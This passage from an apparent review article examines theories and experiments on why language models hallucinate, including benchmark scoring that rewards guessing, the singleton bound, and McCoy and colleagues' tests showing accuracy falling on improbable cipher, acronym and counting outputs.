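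In these proofs, "calibration" means matching the distribution of the training text, not reporting confidence honestly. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure departs from the training text, but it may judge its own accuracy very well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that the usual measure of calibration, which compares stated confidence with accuracy, does not track hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the largest possible error.

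None of these theorems proves that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would model the distribution of text very poorly.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers could train models to avoid errors by abstaining more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common evaluation methods discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is.

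Nine of the ten influential benchmarks in one review gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its instructions may still lead a grader to score an abstention below a fair answer with factual errors.

They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
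| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would average about −0.05 points per question and o4-mini about −0.56.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. When GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were told that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, because it had previously abstained on some questions it could answer correctly.

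They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy under ordinary grading from 0.71 to 0.61. Under an open rubric equivalent to a one-point penalty, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. Accuracy also fell and the open-rubric score rose for the three other models tested. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject this method even though it reduces errors.

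That is an argument about incentives, and the experiment does not show that past grading made today's models hallucinate. A more direct test is to change the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports reinforcement learning that also gave a model some reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how often a model guesses. The result does not explain which answer a model gives when it does guess, which is what the learned-prior hypothesis is about.

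### Logical truths and the probabilities of strings

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) derives errors from logic instead of missing facts. The probability that a statement is true and the probability that its negation is true must add up to 1. A language model spreads probability over strings of words, so its probabilities for a sentence and its negation don't add up this way. For example, "It is raining" might have a probability of 0.001 as the next sentence and "It is not raining" a probability of 0.0002, for a total of 0.0012, with the rest spread over other sentences. For the same reason, a model cannot give every logical truth a probability of 1.

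Asher and Bhar say that a model strongly hallucinates when the probability it gives a claim differs significantly from any probability that a logically consistent assignment could give. By this definition, every model that gives some probability to other sentences strongly hallucinates.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not predict how often a model will say something false. Even if a writer never makes a mistake, the probability that her next sentence is "No square is round" is tiny, because she has other things to write about. A perfect model of her writing would therefore strongly hallucinate by this definition without ever producing a falsehood. When a model has to choose between "yes" and "no", its answer depends on which is more probable, and the theorem does not constrain that.

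They also argue that a model generating a long chain of deductions will eventually make an error, because the probability of the whole chain falls with every step. But the probability of a valid next step can stay the same. If the model gives one valid step a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, that exact chain has a probability of only 0.37, yet a program that always picks the most probable step makes no mistake. Much of the remaining 0.63 may also belong to valid chains worded differently. Predicting errors requires the chance of an invalid step, which the argument does not supply. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 63% if each step has a 1% chance of being invalid, and 1% if each has a chance of one in 10,000.

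Asher and Bhar's experiments are more informative about practice. They replaced the model's handling of negation with an explicit rule, so that the probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A. They report accuracy gains of 13% and 91% on two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models they tested clearly handled negation badly, but that alone does not show that a distribution over strings was the cause.

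### Making errors negligible

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to a different set of theorems from the lower bounds, which their result seems to contradict. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used a method from the theory of computation to prove that, for some ways of defining the correct answers, every language model must err on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues accept this, but show that an infinite set of inputs can have almost no probability. For example, if each positive integer is half as likely to come up as the one before it, the numbers above 100 will almost never come up, although there are infinitely many of them.

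Their own theorem states that, given enough data, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. The theorem assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions and that every training answer is acceptable. The proof uses an algorithm they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question.

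This works because, with enough data, the table already contains almost every question that users ask. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of mostly 20 characters or fewer, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They acknowledge that the amount can be huge and do not suggest building such a system. They want to show only that if hallucination is a practical problem, it is caused by the data or the algorithm, not by the limits of computation.

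The result is compatible with the singleton bound. When the training set contains nearly every question anyone will ask, almost no fact appears only once, so the bound falls to about zero. The disagreement is over whether real training sets can be that complete. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items appearing exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows. Collecting more text does not solve the problem for facts distributed this way.

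### Guesses without evidence and evidence outweighed

In the birthday example, the prompt names an unseen person, and every date fits that name equally well, so the likelihood is flat. The theorem also treats all dates as equally common, so the prior is flat too. The model is wrong 364 times out of 365 because it has no information favoring any date. When GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", by contrast, the prompt contained all the information needed, but on McCoy and colleagues' account a strong prior outweighed it. The singleton theorem therefore accounts for many false statements that involve no conflict between prior and evidence.

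The two explanations can also work together. The theorem sets a minimum for how often a model is wrong, and a text prior may determine which wrong answer it gives. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. If a text prior guides such guesses, they should favour dates that are common in print. The theorem does not imply this pattern, and three guesses are far too few to test for it.

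The proofs and the learned-prior explanation both predict errors on obscure facts. A little-known person's birthday is likely to be missing from the training text, and a sentence stating it is also improbable, so a mistake about it does not favour either explanation. Deterministic tasks separate them better. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts. The bound for poor model families does allow such errors, but it does not predict the lean towards common words that a learned prior would produce.

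The theorems do not support the strict reading. Kalai and Vempala's framework uses a probability distribution over possible worlds to represent uncertainty about which statements are true. The mathematician updates this distribution on the training text by Bayes' rule, but the results hold for any learning algorithm, including ones that do nothing like Bayesian inference.

*The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) comes closer to the learned-prior hypothesis, with a model in which evidence has to outweigh an expectation formed from text. A hidden state determines whether a sequence of zeros and ones strictly alternates or comes from a fair coin. If the sequence has alternated so far and an ideal predictor gives the alternating state a probability of 0.8, it gives the next alternation a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the source is really a coin, the true probability is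 0.5, so the predictor is overconfident even though it has made the best possible use of the text.

A second source, such as a retrieved document, may then report that the sequence is random. If such reports are right 70% of the time, the probability of the alternating state falls only to 63%, so the predictor still favours the wrong state. If they are right 90% of the time, it falls to 31%. Corielli proves that the report makes the correct state more probable than the wrong one exactly when the report's reliability exceeds the probability that the predictor had given to the wrong state, here 80%.

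This is the simplest form of the trade-off between prior and evidence, but Corielli builds Bayesian updating into the predictor, so the proof cannot show that trained networks behave this way. The proof also assumes that the predictor has learned what the report means. A model that has not learned to treat retrieved documents as evidence may ignore even reliable ones.

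## Experiments on tasks with one correct answer

McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven tasks and five language models, and their results are still the main experimental support for the as-if reading. The models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The scores below show how accuracy varied with probability in those five models. Models in 2026 are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

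### The tasks

| Task | What the model has to do | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Decode or encode a message | Probability of the message, size of the shift |
| Reversal | Put the words of a sentence in reverse order | Probability of the sentence |
| Article swapping | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the sentence |
| Pig Latin | Translate into or out of a playground language | Probability of the sentence, variant of the language |
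| Acronyms | Join the first letters of seven words | Probability of the answer and of the listed words, first or second letters |
| Counting | Count the words or characters in a list | Length of the list, type of item |
| Sorting | Put a list in order | Direction of the order |
| Linear function | Multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32 | The two constants |
| Multiplication | Multiply two three-digit numbers | How the numbers are written |
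| Keyboard cipher | Replace each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard | Whether the prompt describes the keyboard |
| Birthdays | Give a public figure's date of birth | How often the name appears online |

Apart from recalling birthdays, which nobody can work out from a name, each task has a simple procedure that works equally well for every input. For example, someone who can reverse one list of words can reverse any other list of the same length.

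The multiplication task and the keyboard cipher tested other effects of learning from text. GPT-4 got 46% of the products right when the numbers were written in digits and 17% when they were written in words with alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". The correct answers were the same, so their probability as text cannot explain the difference. GPT-4 scored 0% on the keyboard cipher and 12% when the prompt listed the replacement for every letter.

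Several tasks involve single letters, although models receive tokens. To find out whether this caused the errors, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens. GPT-4 made one mistake ("beckend" for "backend"). GPT-3.5 made two, not counting cases where it put hyphens instead of spaces between the letters. The other three models also did well on a spelling test. Using a spelling within another task may still be harder for a model than reciting it. But the models made similar errors when reversing sentences and counting words, which do not depend on spelling.

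Another objection is that the prompts were too basic. Each contained a description of the task, a request for the answer, and an example if the instructions might otherwise be unclear. GPT-4 did much better at reversal in the ChatGPT interface than through the programming interface used in the study, and better on many of the tasks when it could write and run code, but the researchers saw these improvements only in informal tests. McCoy and colleagues think it matters more that both conditions in a comparison have the same prompt. They also gave models several solved examples, and asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step. Accuracy was higher with step-by-step prompts, but probability still affected it under both methods.

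### Probable and improbable answers

To vary output probability, the researchers used 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, as the most probable group. For the middle group, they used the language model RoBERTa to replace some words in these sentences with grammatical but unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. For the least probable group, they shuffled the words within each middle-group sentence, leaving the first and last in place. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

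An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly, apart from small matters such as quotation marks. GPT-4's accuracy fell on every task:

| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 97% | 53% |
| Article swapping | 83% | 2% |
| Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Acronyms | 76% | 67% |

The groups could also differ in ways that have nothing to do with output probability, such as length. The researchers therefore fitted logistic regressions, which predict the log-odds of a correct answer from several measurements at once. For the rot-13 task, the equation was

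log-odds(correct) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × output log probability + *b*₂ × input log probability + *b*₃ × input tokens + *b*₄ × output tokens + *b*₅ × characters

A positive *b*₁ means that, of two messages alike in the other four respects, the model is more likely to decode the one with the more probable answer. The estimate of *b*₁ differed significantly from zero for both GPT models.

This method can't separate the effects of input and output probability when the two are closely correlated, as they were in article swapping, where the input and output contain the same words in nearly the same order. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared four versions of the task, all based on the probable sentences. When the correct output was a normal sentence, GPT-4 scored 83% and 62%, depending on the direction of the swap. When the input was normal and the output ungrammatical, it scored 57% and 5%. The averages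 support output probability as the cause, but 62% and 57% are close, and the type of ungrammatical sentence clearly mattered too.

Output probability had a significant effect in 23 of the 25 combinations of the five tasks and five models. One of the two exceptions was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers. It decoded no messages correctly in any group, so its accuracy did not differ between groups. This is a floor effect, and it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

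The other exception, Claude 3 on acronyms, is more informative because the researchers gave each model 1,000 lists in each of five probability groups, so a large effect would have been visible. If output probability made no difference, a result at least as strong as Claude 3's would occur by chance 38% of the time.

Using GPT-2 to estimate the probabilities may have hidden a small effect. The choice of model hardly matters for whole sentences, because any model of English should assign shuffled words a lower probability than news prose. But the acronym task relied on GPT-2's ranking of 2,303 single words in capital letters, and another model might rank many of them differently. Such mismatches usually make a real effect look weaker.

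The acronym results also help interpret the much larger effects on sentences. A model asked to produce "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" might think the user wants a garbled sentence repaired, which could lower its accuracy even if it was able to do the task. This misreading is unlikely with acronyms because every answer was a real seven-letter word or name, from "STOPPED" to "GAMELIN". The effect remained, but it was modest for GPT-4 and larger for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell from 39% to 18%.

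The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the most probable ones right and 11% of the least probable. GPT-3.5 scored between 2% and 5%, too low to compare, so the researchers also counted how many single-letter changes would correct each answer. By this measure, GPT-3.5 also did worse on improbable inputs. For GPT-4, input probability had no significant effect on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In counting, it had small effects in both directions. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting common words than rare ones, but slightly better at counting emojis than letters. Birthdays were the only task in which input probability had a large effect on every model.

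### Counting to 29 and to 30

Counting tests the effect of output probability without relying on GPT-2. The researchers gave each model 30 lists of every length from 1 to 100 and compared its accuracy at each length with how often that number appears in web text. Small numbers are both more common and easier to count to, which makes the effect of frequency difficult to isolate.

The correlations here are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and range from −1 to 1. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy correlated at 0.84 with how common the number is and 0.70 with its size, ignoring the sign. For Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Frequency predicted accuracy better than size did for every model except Llama 3. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are common in text but no easier to count to than their neighbours.

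In regressions that included both a number's frequency and its size, frequency had a significant effect on how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted words, but size did not. Both had a significant effect on counting characters. When McCoy and colleagues compared unusually common numbers with their immediate neighbours, the models did much better on the common numbers.

A model can score higher on lists of 30 without counting them more carefully. A program that answered "30" for every list of about that length would always be right on lists of 30 and always wrong on lists of 29. GPT-4 answered "30" for one list of 30 letters and for another of 29. A learned prior would similarly raise accuracy when the common answer is correct and lower it when it isn't.

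### Common and rare versions of a task

The researchers tested the effect of task frequency by comparing pairs of tasks that need the same kind of procedure. The clearest case is the shift cipher. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. These are the three most common shifts in web text. GPT-4 got less than 3% right for every other shift, including 12. The size of the shift cannot explain this, since GPT-4 scored only 2% with a shift of 2.

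GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-12. The other two models scored near zero on both. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general procedure, but its accuracy was still highest on rot-13.

Acronyms offer a cleaner comparison because both versions of the task had the same correct answers, so output probability cannot explain a difference in accuracy. People often form acronyms from the first letters of words and hardly ever from the second letters. GPT-4 got 76% of first-letter acronyms right and 3% of second-letter ones. Given seven words whose second letters spell "PARTIES", it answered "PLEEGET". All five models showed a significant difference in accuracy between the two versions.

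For linear functions, the common version was multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The rare version was multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. GPT-4 scored 33% on the common version and 0% on the rare one. In a second test, McCoy and colleagues chose the inputs so that both functions gave the same answers, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%. Llama 3's scores on the two functions did not differ significantly, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both.

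It isn't clear whether the models had learned to calculate the common function or had memorised pairs of temperatures. Accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, even for temperatures above 500 degrees, which people seldom write about. But it also rose, by a smaller amount, when the researchers added a sentence stating only that the model must return an answer based on an input. Wording therefore causes some variation that task frequency does not explain.

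In Pig Latin, a speaker moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Boar Etruscan, a variant invented for the experiment, adds "-uv" instead. GPT-4 correctly translated 39% of sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan.

They also compared real variants of Pig Latin, which differ only in how they treat words that start with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, a large public collection of text, they found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these variants, respectively. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the frequency of the variant, from 23% to 42%. Frequency had a significant effect on translation into Pig Latin for every model except Llama 3, but on translation back into English only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0.

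McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than writing one. Output probability could also account for part of the difference, because a sentence full of "-hay" endings is improbable text as well as the product of a rare task.

The sorting experiment has the best control for task difficulty. GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting words in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse alphabetical order. The phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in web text as "in reverse alphabetical order". Sorting numbers tests whether reverse order is harder in itself. "In descending order" is about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order", and GPT-4 scored 80% for descending and 82% for ascending, so reversing the order made little difference when the phrase for it was common.

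These comparisons support the prediction about task frequency, but they are weaker evidence for a prior over word sequences. In the Bayesian argument, practice improves the likelihood, and almost any learning system does better at tasks it has practised. The comparisons of probable and improbable answers and the errors themselves are more direct evidence about the prior.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

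GPT-4 was fairly good at rot-13, and its wrong answers were close to the correct text. Correcting one took an average of 3.4 single-letter changes. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and the output was often unrelated to the message.

Many of the near misses contained a likelier, similar-looking word in place of an unlikely one. For example, GPT-4 read "chanted" as "changed". "A very beige responsibility" became "a very big responsibility", and "even for a monument" became "even for a moment". In the Pig Latin task, GPT-4 similarly turned "yet with rust" into "yet with trust". In the article-swapping task, it turned a shuffled string into "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in", which is closer to English than the correct answer.

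Not all near misses favored the more likely text. GPT-4 decoded a question about the independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia as one about the "impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis", which is surely the less likely phrase. It also wrote "UNCLERA" for the acronym "UNCLEAR", although a preference for common text should have helped it find the real word. These look like slips in handling letters or tokens, which a text prior does not explain. The prior explains a tendency among the errors, which is strongest where a likely word is close to an unlikely one.

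On the Bayesian account, the prior largely determines the answer when a model has hardly learned a cipher and the likelihood is almost flat. GPT-4 produced famous quotations, but also ordinary sentences unrelated to the message. For example, with a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, made the evidence flat on purpose. They gave small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string fits all 26 shifts equally well, counting a shift of zero. They assumed that

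log-odds of an answer = prior log-odds + evidence from the prompt + noise

With no evidence in the prompt, any consistent preference has to come from the first term, and averaging the model's log-odds over many strings gives a good estimate of that term. All three models tested clearly preferred some shifts to others, and the pattern of preferences differed from model to model.

Cheng and colleagues state that they use Bayes' rule to summarise the models' behaviour, without assuming that the models apply it, so their result belongs to the as-if reading. It shows that a model's answers can follow a stable preference when the input gives no reason for one. The preference is among shifts, though. It also differs between models, even though all of them learned from large amounts of similar web text, which suggests that general word statistics are not its only source.

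### Ciphers on a later model

No one seems to have repeated the eleven-task study on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest test is a cipher experiment in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which used models from 2024. Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the training text, which lets a model score well from memory. Musawi and Lu used shift ciphers because anyone can make up new messages without changing the difficulty. They wrote 25 texts in English words and 25 in nonsense words.

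Most of the models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, scored zero or close to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better, with these results for the prompt that left it free to answer in its own way:

| GPT-4o's task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding into English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding into nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
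| Encoding nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Each figure comes from only 25 messages, but the main differences are large. GPT-4o was far better at decoding when the answer was English, as McCoy and colleagues would predict. It was also better with the common shift of 3, but only for English words. When decoding, GPT-4o still favored English answers even though it wrote out the letter replacements first, which should make relying on that preference unnecessary.

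The encoding results fit the original predictions less well. The correct output is a meaningless string whether the input is English or nonsense, so output probability should make little difference. Yet with a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly encoded 64% of the English texts and 4% of the nonsense ones. Musawi and Lu suggest that it had memorised common words and their encoded forms. McCoy and colleagues had proposed the same explanation for GPT-4's smaller difference on rot-13. Memorisation could also explain part of the advantage for English texts in decoding. Nonsense words probably also take more tokens, which would make them harder to encode and decode.

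### Scrambled expressions

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on another task with one correct answer, restoring the order of scrambled four-character expressions. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have many such fixed expressions. A Chinese one reads "draw snake add feet" and means to spoil something by adding what it doesn't need. A reader who knows it can recover the order from "add feet draw snake". The researchers collected about 4,000 expressions and removed unsuitable ones, including any whose characters could form a second expression. They used all 23 wrong orders of each of the remaining 3,543. They ran the test, called OrderProbe, between October 2025 and January 2026 on models from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

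Without examples or instructions to reason, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions, averaging 21%. Native or highly proficient speakers, tested on a sample of the same inputs, restored 89% in simplified Chinese, 84% in traditional Chinese, 73% in Japanese and 47% in Korean.

Accuracy depended strongly on how common the expression was:

| Script | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
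| Simplified Chinese | 36.8% | 25.4% | 14.7% |
| Traditional Chinese | 31.2% | 20.7% | 11.6% |
| Japanese | 29.5% | 19.8% | 10.9% |
| Korean | 10.8% | 5.6% | 2.4% |

Kang and colleagues report averages of 30.2%, 19.5% and 9.9%. A plain mean of the four scripts gives slightly lower figures for the first two, 27.1% and 17.9%, but accuracy fell as frequency fell in every script.

The way the characters were scrambled mattered even more than frequency. The researchers tried to predict which expressions a model would restore and measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Frequency alone scored 0.615. A group of structural measurements scored 0.688. These were how many neighbouring characters were still together, how far the characters had moved, and the grammatical type of the expression. Frequency and structure together scored 0.735, so each added information that the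 other lacked.

Models also restored the correct character order in 16.8% of made-up expressions that appear in no dictionary, compared with 30.4% of real ones under the same conditions. The order in the made-up ones followed from the characters' meanings, so a model could sometimes work it out without having seen the expression.

The low overall scores are partly due to the prompt. The study describes the task as giving the restored expression and a short explanation, but the basic prompt it prints asks only for the meaning, without mentioning that the characters are out of order. When the researchers asked for the restored expression alone, on a sample of 200 inputs, accuracy was 43.5%. Telling models to work out the likely order before answering raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%. These differences make the comparison with people doubtful, but they do not explain why common expressions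 were easier than rare ones under the same prompt.

Frequency has an effect in the direction the learned-prior hypothesis predicts, but the task differs from McCoy and colleagues'. In the cipher task, the prior biases the model against an unlikely correct answer. Here, the answer must be an ordering of the four given characters, and the correct ordering is the only one people commonly write. A model with a perfect text prior would therefore always answer correctly, even for a rare expression. The model may fail on rare expressions because it has learned them poorly, because it substitutes a more common expression that shares some of their characters, or both. Related but incorrect expressions made up an estimated 12.8% of all outputs. Literal readings of the scrambled characters were more frequent, at 31.5%, and a preference for common expressions does not explain them.

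## Experiments with step-by-step reasoning

In the Bayesian account, a prior over text outweighs the evidence only when the evidence is weak. Writing out the steps should strengthen the evidence, because decoding one letter is easier than decoding a whole message, and the model then only has to join the letters. A chain of thought should therefore reduce or even remove the prior's influence. But the model can also make an error at each step, and some researchers think that small errors accumulating with length can explain failures on long tasks without any prior over text.

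### Seven-letter words in 25 ciphers

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with shift ciphers. They used single words of seven letters, each made up of a three-letter token and a four-letter token, so that neither length nor tokenisation could explain differences between words. They ranked the words by their log probability under GPT-2 and formed five groups, from common words such as "mariner" and "shrines" down to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They then encoded every word with all 25 shifts and gave GPT-4 100 words from each group, using four prompts:

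- The standard prompt described the cipher and gave one solved example without any steps.
- The text prompt showed how to decode a word one letter at a time.
- The arithmetic prompt listed each letter's position in the alphabet and showed how to turn a letter into a number, subtract the shift and turn the result back into a letter.
- The number prompt set the same task with sequences of numbers in place of words.

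With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. Decoding letter by letter raised its average accuracy to 32%, and the arithmetic prompt raised it further. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on number sequences.

A program that applied the rule exactly would get every word right. If each step had some chance of failing, accuracy would fall as the shift grew. A model that had memorised familiar ciphers would do best on rot-13, and one that relied on a text prior would do best on probable words. GPT-4 showed all three patterns. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. The recovery suggests that it sometimes decoded forwards, since moving a letter one place forward undoes a shift of 25. On rot-13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B followed similar trends.

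To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds(correct) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × output log probability + *b*₂ × input log probability + *b*₃ × frequency of the shift + *b*₄ × shift + *b*₅ × min(shift, 26 − shift)

The last term is the smallest number of places a letter must move in either direction. Every predictor except the input's log probability had a highly significant effect. The jump at 13 is especially good evidence of memorisation, because a shift of 13 requires the most movement when a model can decode in both directions.

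Some of the errors in the steps followed a pattern. For shifts of 20 to 23, the shifts GPT-4 applied clustered around two values, the correct shift and 26 minus that shift. It apparently confused the two directions, for example moving a letter 21 places forward instead of back. The answer's frequency in text does not explain this mistake.

### Right letters, wrong word

The written steps also make it possible to see where the preference for common words takes effect. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answer. These are the counts for 100 words of each kind:

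| Shift and type of word | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, most probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, least probable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, most probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, least probable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got all seven letters right for 16 common words and 16 improbable ones, so the whole gap between 70% and 26% arose when it turned the letters into a final answer. With a shift of 4, it got the letters right for 26 common words and 21 improbable ones, so most of the gap there also arose at that last step.

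Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a model that decodes S, T, A and Z but answers "STAY". The change corrects the answer if the Z was a decoding error, but makes it wrong if the message was "STAZ". With a shift of 4, GPT-4 changed correctly decoded letters in its final answer for 14 of 21 improbable words but only 7 of 26 common ones. They report that its final answers were generally less accurate than the decoded letters would have been if simply joined together. In these four sets of counts, that is true only for improbable words at a shift of 4. In the other three, changing the letters corrected more answers than it made wrong.

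When decoding rot-13, GPT-4 reached the right answer for 19 improbable words despite getting letters wrong in its intermediate steps. With a shift of 4, it did so only once. A preference for common text cannot explain the 19 correct answers, because the words were improbable. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had also learned to decode rot-13 words directly, without the intermediate steps, from the many examples online.

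GPT-4 depended on the letters it wrote. When told to work out each letter but print an asterisk instead, it did about as badly as it did with no steps. Errors in the solved example made little difference, so the example seems mainly to have shown the model what format to use.

### What the number version shows

GPT-4's near-perfect score on number sequences shows that it could do the arithmetic, repeat it for each item and collect the results. Its failures on words therefore do not come from a general inability to carry out a procedure of this length.

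Unlike the cipher, however, the number version does not require converting between letters and positions in the alphabet. It also removes any bias toward familiar words, since one short sequence of numbers is usually about as probable as another. We cannot tell from the near-perfect score alone which change helped more. The counts above suggest that both matter. GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in most of the common words, which points to trouble with the letters themselves, and it then treated common and improbable words very differently.

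### Reasoning models

GPT-4 wrote out its steps because researchers prompted it to. Reasoning models learn to do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested one of the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. They reused several tasks from their tests of earlier models. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which the researchers used as a second measure of difficulty.

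Output probability still affected o1-preview's accuracy. On shift ciphers, the model decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. It was also more accurate when the answer was probable in translating from Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists. On all four tasks, it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

Task frequency had a weaker effect. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, including first-letter and second-letter acronyms, o1-preview scored about equally well on both versions. Many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12 when the messages were improbable,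 though it decoded both equally well when they were probable.

Token counts showed differences that accuracy did not. The model got 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms right, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. It also used far more tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13. For the other three pairs, the counts were almost the same.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Even after reinforcement learning, the model may still favour probable text whenever it generates a token. It may also favour chains of thought that lead to plausible-looking answers. Tests of other early reasoning models show signs of this second cause. When Musawi and Lu gave nonsense words to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, it decoded none of them correctly. It often treated its results as possible errors because they were not English, and it reached the token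 limit without answering.

Musawi and Lu also tried one nonsense message on DeepSeek-R1. It decoded the message correctly after a long chain of thought that repeatedly described the result as making no sense in English. It failed all five times it was asked to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which should give "udnler coptzh". R1 worked out the right letters but swapped two neighbouring ones in four of its answers, giving "copthz" twice and "udnelr" twice, and replaced a letter in the fifth. The pair "th" is much more common in English than "tz", so a text prior may have contributed, but an ordinary copying error would look the same.

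*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test. It uses 262 short texts, such as a sentence giving a person's passport number, encoded with nine kinds of cipher. The models saw three solved examples and had to work out the rule themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, got 45% right, ahead of o1 at 41% and DeepSeek-R1 at 26%. Models often replaced words with synonyms, which suggests they decoded part of a text and guessed the rest from its meaning.

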